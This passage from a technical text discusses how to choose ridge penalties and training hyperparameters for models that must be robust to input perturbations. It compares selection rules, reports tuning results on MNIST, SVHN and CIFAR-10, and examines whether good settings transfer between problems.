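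This also determines how fine the grid must be. If each penalty is twice the one before, using the best grid value instead of the exact optimum adds at most 0.009 to the risk in this example, wherever the grid starts. If each is ten times the one before, it can add up to 0.074, which is more than ignoring the noise adds. On a fine grid, validation scores near the minimum are so similar that the chosen penalty may vary considerably between samples, but the risk will hardly change.

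Misjudging an adversary's radius can be more serious. In the earlier linear example with unlimited data and a true radius of 0.5, the lowest adversarial risk is 1.76. Planning for a radius of 0.25 raises the risk to 1.84, and planning for 0.75 raises it to 1.86. Planning for 0.89 or more leads to discarding the inputs altogether, which raises the risk to 2.00, only slightly below the 2.05 from ignoring the adversary.

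Neural networks can be more sensitive too, as the seven-point loss that Pang and colleagues saw with a lower weight decay shows.

### Estimating the penalty without a grid

Because the bottom of the curve is flat, a rough estimate of the best ridge penalty is often good enough. Timmermans and Alvarez calculate one from the training data. For clean inputs, the best penalty satisfies

λ = (σ²/n) / (weighted average of aⱼ²),

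where aⱼ is the true coefficient along principal direction j and its weight is proportional to γⱼ²/(γⱼ + λ)³. Since λ also appears in the weights, the method starts with a guess, computes the right-hand side, and repeats the calculation with the result until it settles.

The true coefficients and σ² are unknown, so a preliminary ridge fit is used to estimate both. Without a penalty, the noise estimate is approximately the mean squared residual divided by 1 − d/n. In the ridge example, this is 0.8/0.8 = 1, the correct value. When coefficients outnumber cases, the residuals can all be zero, so the noise estimate comes from two-fold cross-validation instead.

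Timmermans and Alvarez prove that the repeated calculation converges if the label noise is small enough and the true values are known. In simulations with estimated values, the resulting penalty gave close to the lowest possible error across a wide range of sample sizes and noise levels, and did considerably better than a fixed default. Their tests used only synthetic data and clean inputs, so an analyst who expects noisy inputs still has to increase the penalty.

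Another approach needs only an upper limit on the length of the true coefficients. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) derives the penalty that minimises the worst-case risk. When the label noise has constant variance, this penalty is V/B, with the limit in place of the unknown B. An analyst with a range of plausible values of B can use their average instead, which minimises the average risk. The derivation also covers label noise that varies in size or is correlated over time, where the guarantees for cross-validation are unclear. It assumes that the number of inputs stays fixed as the sample grows.

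The worst-case argument extends to noisy inputs, because at any penalty the excess risk in the ridge formula rises with B. Suppose the analyst in the ridge example knows only that B is at most 2. Putting 2 into the formula for λ\* gives a penalty of 0.375 and an actual excess risk of 0.339, compared with the minimum of 0.333.

### Three rules for the trade-off

Once every penalty has a clean score and a perturbed score, the analyst needs a rule for choosing between them. The most direct is to minimise perturbed risk, which makes sense if nearly all new inputs will be disturbed. A second is to minimise a weighted sum of the two risks. The third is to minimise perturbed risk among the penalties whose loss of clean accuracy stays within a cap. In the ridge example they give:

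| Rule | Penalty λ | Standard risk | Perturbed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perturbed risk | 0.50 | 1.200 | 1.333 |
| Lowest sum, equal weights | 0.35 | 1.177 | 1.342 |
| Standard risk at most 1% above its minimum | 0.36 | 1.178 | 1.340 |

The 1% cap gives almost the same penalty as equal weights. A 3% cap would have no effect, because even the penalty with the lowest perturbed risk stays within it.

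A weighted sum suits an analyst who can estimate how often the disturbance will occur. A cap on the loss of clean accuracy is easier to set when the application has a minimum acceptable accuracy, but it can allow a loss right up to the limit for a tiny gain in robustness. With a weighted sum, further loss is accepted only while the gain in robustness outweighs it.

Duesterwald and colleagues used a cap to tune the training radius and the share of attacked images in each training batch. They tried 50 combinations on a grid, with these results:

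| Data | Cap on loss of clean accuracy | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | None | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| MNIST | 1.6 points | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | None | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| SVHN | 14 points | 85.6% | 38.3% |

On SVHN, choosing by robust accuracy alone lowers clean accuracy by 14.7 points and raises robust accuracy by 1.7 points. On MNIST, the chosen model's clean accuracy is 1.8 points below the 99.8% of ordinary training, slightly more than the cap allows. If the cap is strict, the analyst should therefore leave a margin. With very tight caps, random search sometimes found no acceptable setting.

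Mendes and colleagues compared selection by clean error, by adversarial error and by the average of the two. Zimmer and Karame first searched for settings with high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, which they measured as the lower of the accuracies under transfer and query attacks. They then chose the most robust setting that lost at most 5% of clean accuracy. For a single network, tuning weight decay, learning rate, momentum and batch size together gave 87% clean accuracy, 51% under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks, compared with averages of 92%, 8% and 28% over the settings they had tried earlier. Adversarial training reached 69% and 68% under the same attacks with only one point less clean accuracy, so tuning these settings does not replace it.

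### Does a good value transfer?

The evidence gives little support for copying a penalty from a similar problem to avoid a search. Yadav and colleagues varied the ridge penalty λ for kernel machines on four image data sets, holding the kernel width fixed. Small and moderate penalties made little difference to accuracy. Much larger ones improved robustness to strong attacks on three of the data sets but lowered clean accuracy, and they brought no consistent benefit on the fourth, SVHN. No single value was best across all data sets and attack strengths.

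The sweep used only PGD attacks, and the best λ might change with the kernel's width. For the sweep's Laplacian kernel, a narrower width generally improved robustness under stronger attacks. In their main comparison, Yadav and colleagues selected each model by its clean validation accuracy, so those results do not show how robust a kernel machine could be if tuned for an attack.

Settings also transfer poorly between networks and datasets. Pang and colleagues found that a weight decay of 0.0005, which works well for standard networks on CIFAR-10, gave much worse results with several other activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers), so they used 0.00005 for those. Duesterwald and colleagues found that the most robust settings differed between MNIST and SVHN, and that robustness on SVHN had several separate peaks.

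Good settings for ordinary training are not necessarily good for adversarial training. Mendes and colleagues tested 19,208 configurations in which a phase of ordinary training preceded adversarial training. Allowing the two phases to have different learning rates, momentum and batch sizes lowered the best achievable adversarial error by a relative 5% on average. When the first phase's settings were already fixed, tuning the second phase separately lowered adversarial error by up to 43%. The largest improvements came with lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. The study did not vary weight decay.

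Ridge theory gives one reason to expect these failures. The part of the penalty that controls variance, V/B, depends on the numbers of inputs and cases, but the part that protects against noise, τ², does not. In the ridge example, having ten times as many cases lowers the best penalty from 0.5 to 0.275 for noisy inputs, and from 0.2 to 0.02 for clean inputs. For kernel models, Ribeiro and colleagues similarly recommend a default training radius that shrinks like 1/√n for accuracy on clean data, but one tied to the expected attack radius for robustness.

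### Defaults and tuning practice

Many researchers nevertheless use a conventional value. Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, and only two of the methods stopped training early to avoid overfitting.

Their default recipe uses a weight decay of 0.0005, batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.1. They train for 110 epochs, divide the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 105, and keep the version with the best accuracy under 10-step PGD. They warn that their findings may not apply to other data sets. Zimmer and Karame also take 0.0005 as the typical weight decay for ordinary CIFAR-10 training.

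For kernel ridge regression, Ribeiro and colleagues cross-validated over penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. These tenfold steps are coarse by the standard of the ridge example. For their adversarial method, they used the default radius and tuned only the kernel width, yet it performed as well as kernel ridge regression or better on the clean benchmark data.

The size of the validation set limits what a finer search can achieve. Ghiasi and colleagues hold back a tenth of the training images, which is 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. At a robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points with 5,000 images and 1.6 points with 1,000. Comparing two networks on the same images reduces the uncertainty in their difference, but 1,000 images may still be too few to detect a gain of half a point.

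A full grid soon becomes impractical when several settings need tuning. Duesterwald and colleagues compared grid search, random search and an adaptive method that uses earlier results to decide what to try next. With two settings to tune, all three came close to their best results after about 50 trials. Random search did best with few trials, and the adaptive method did best with more.
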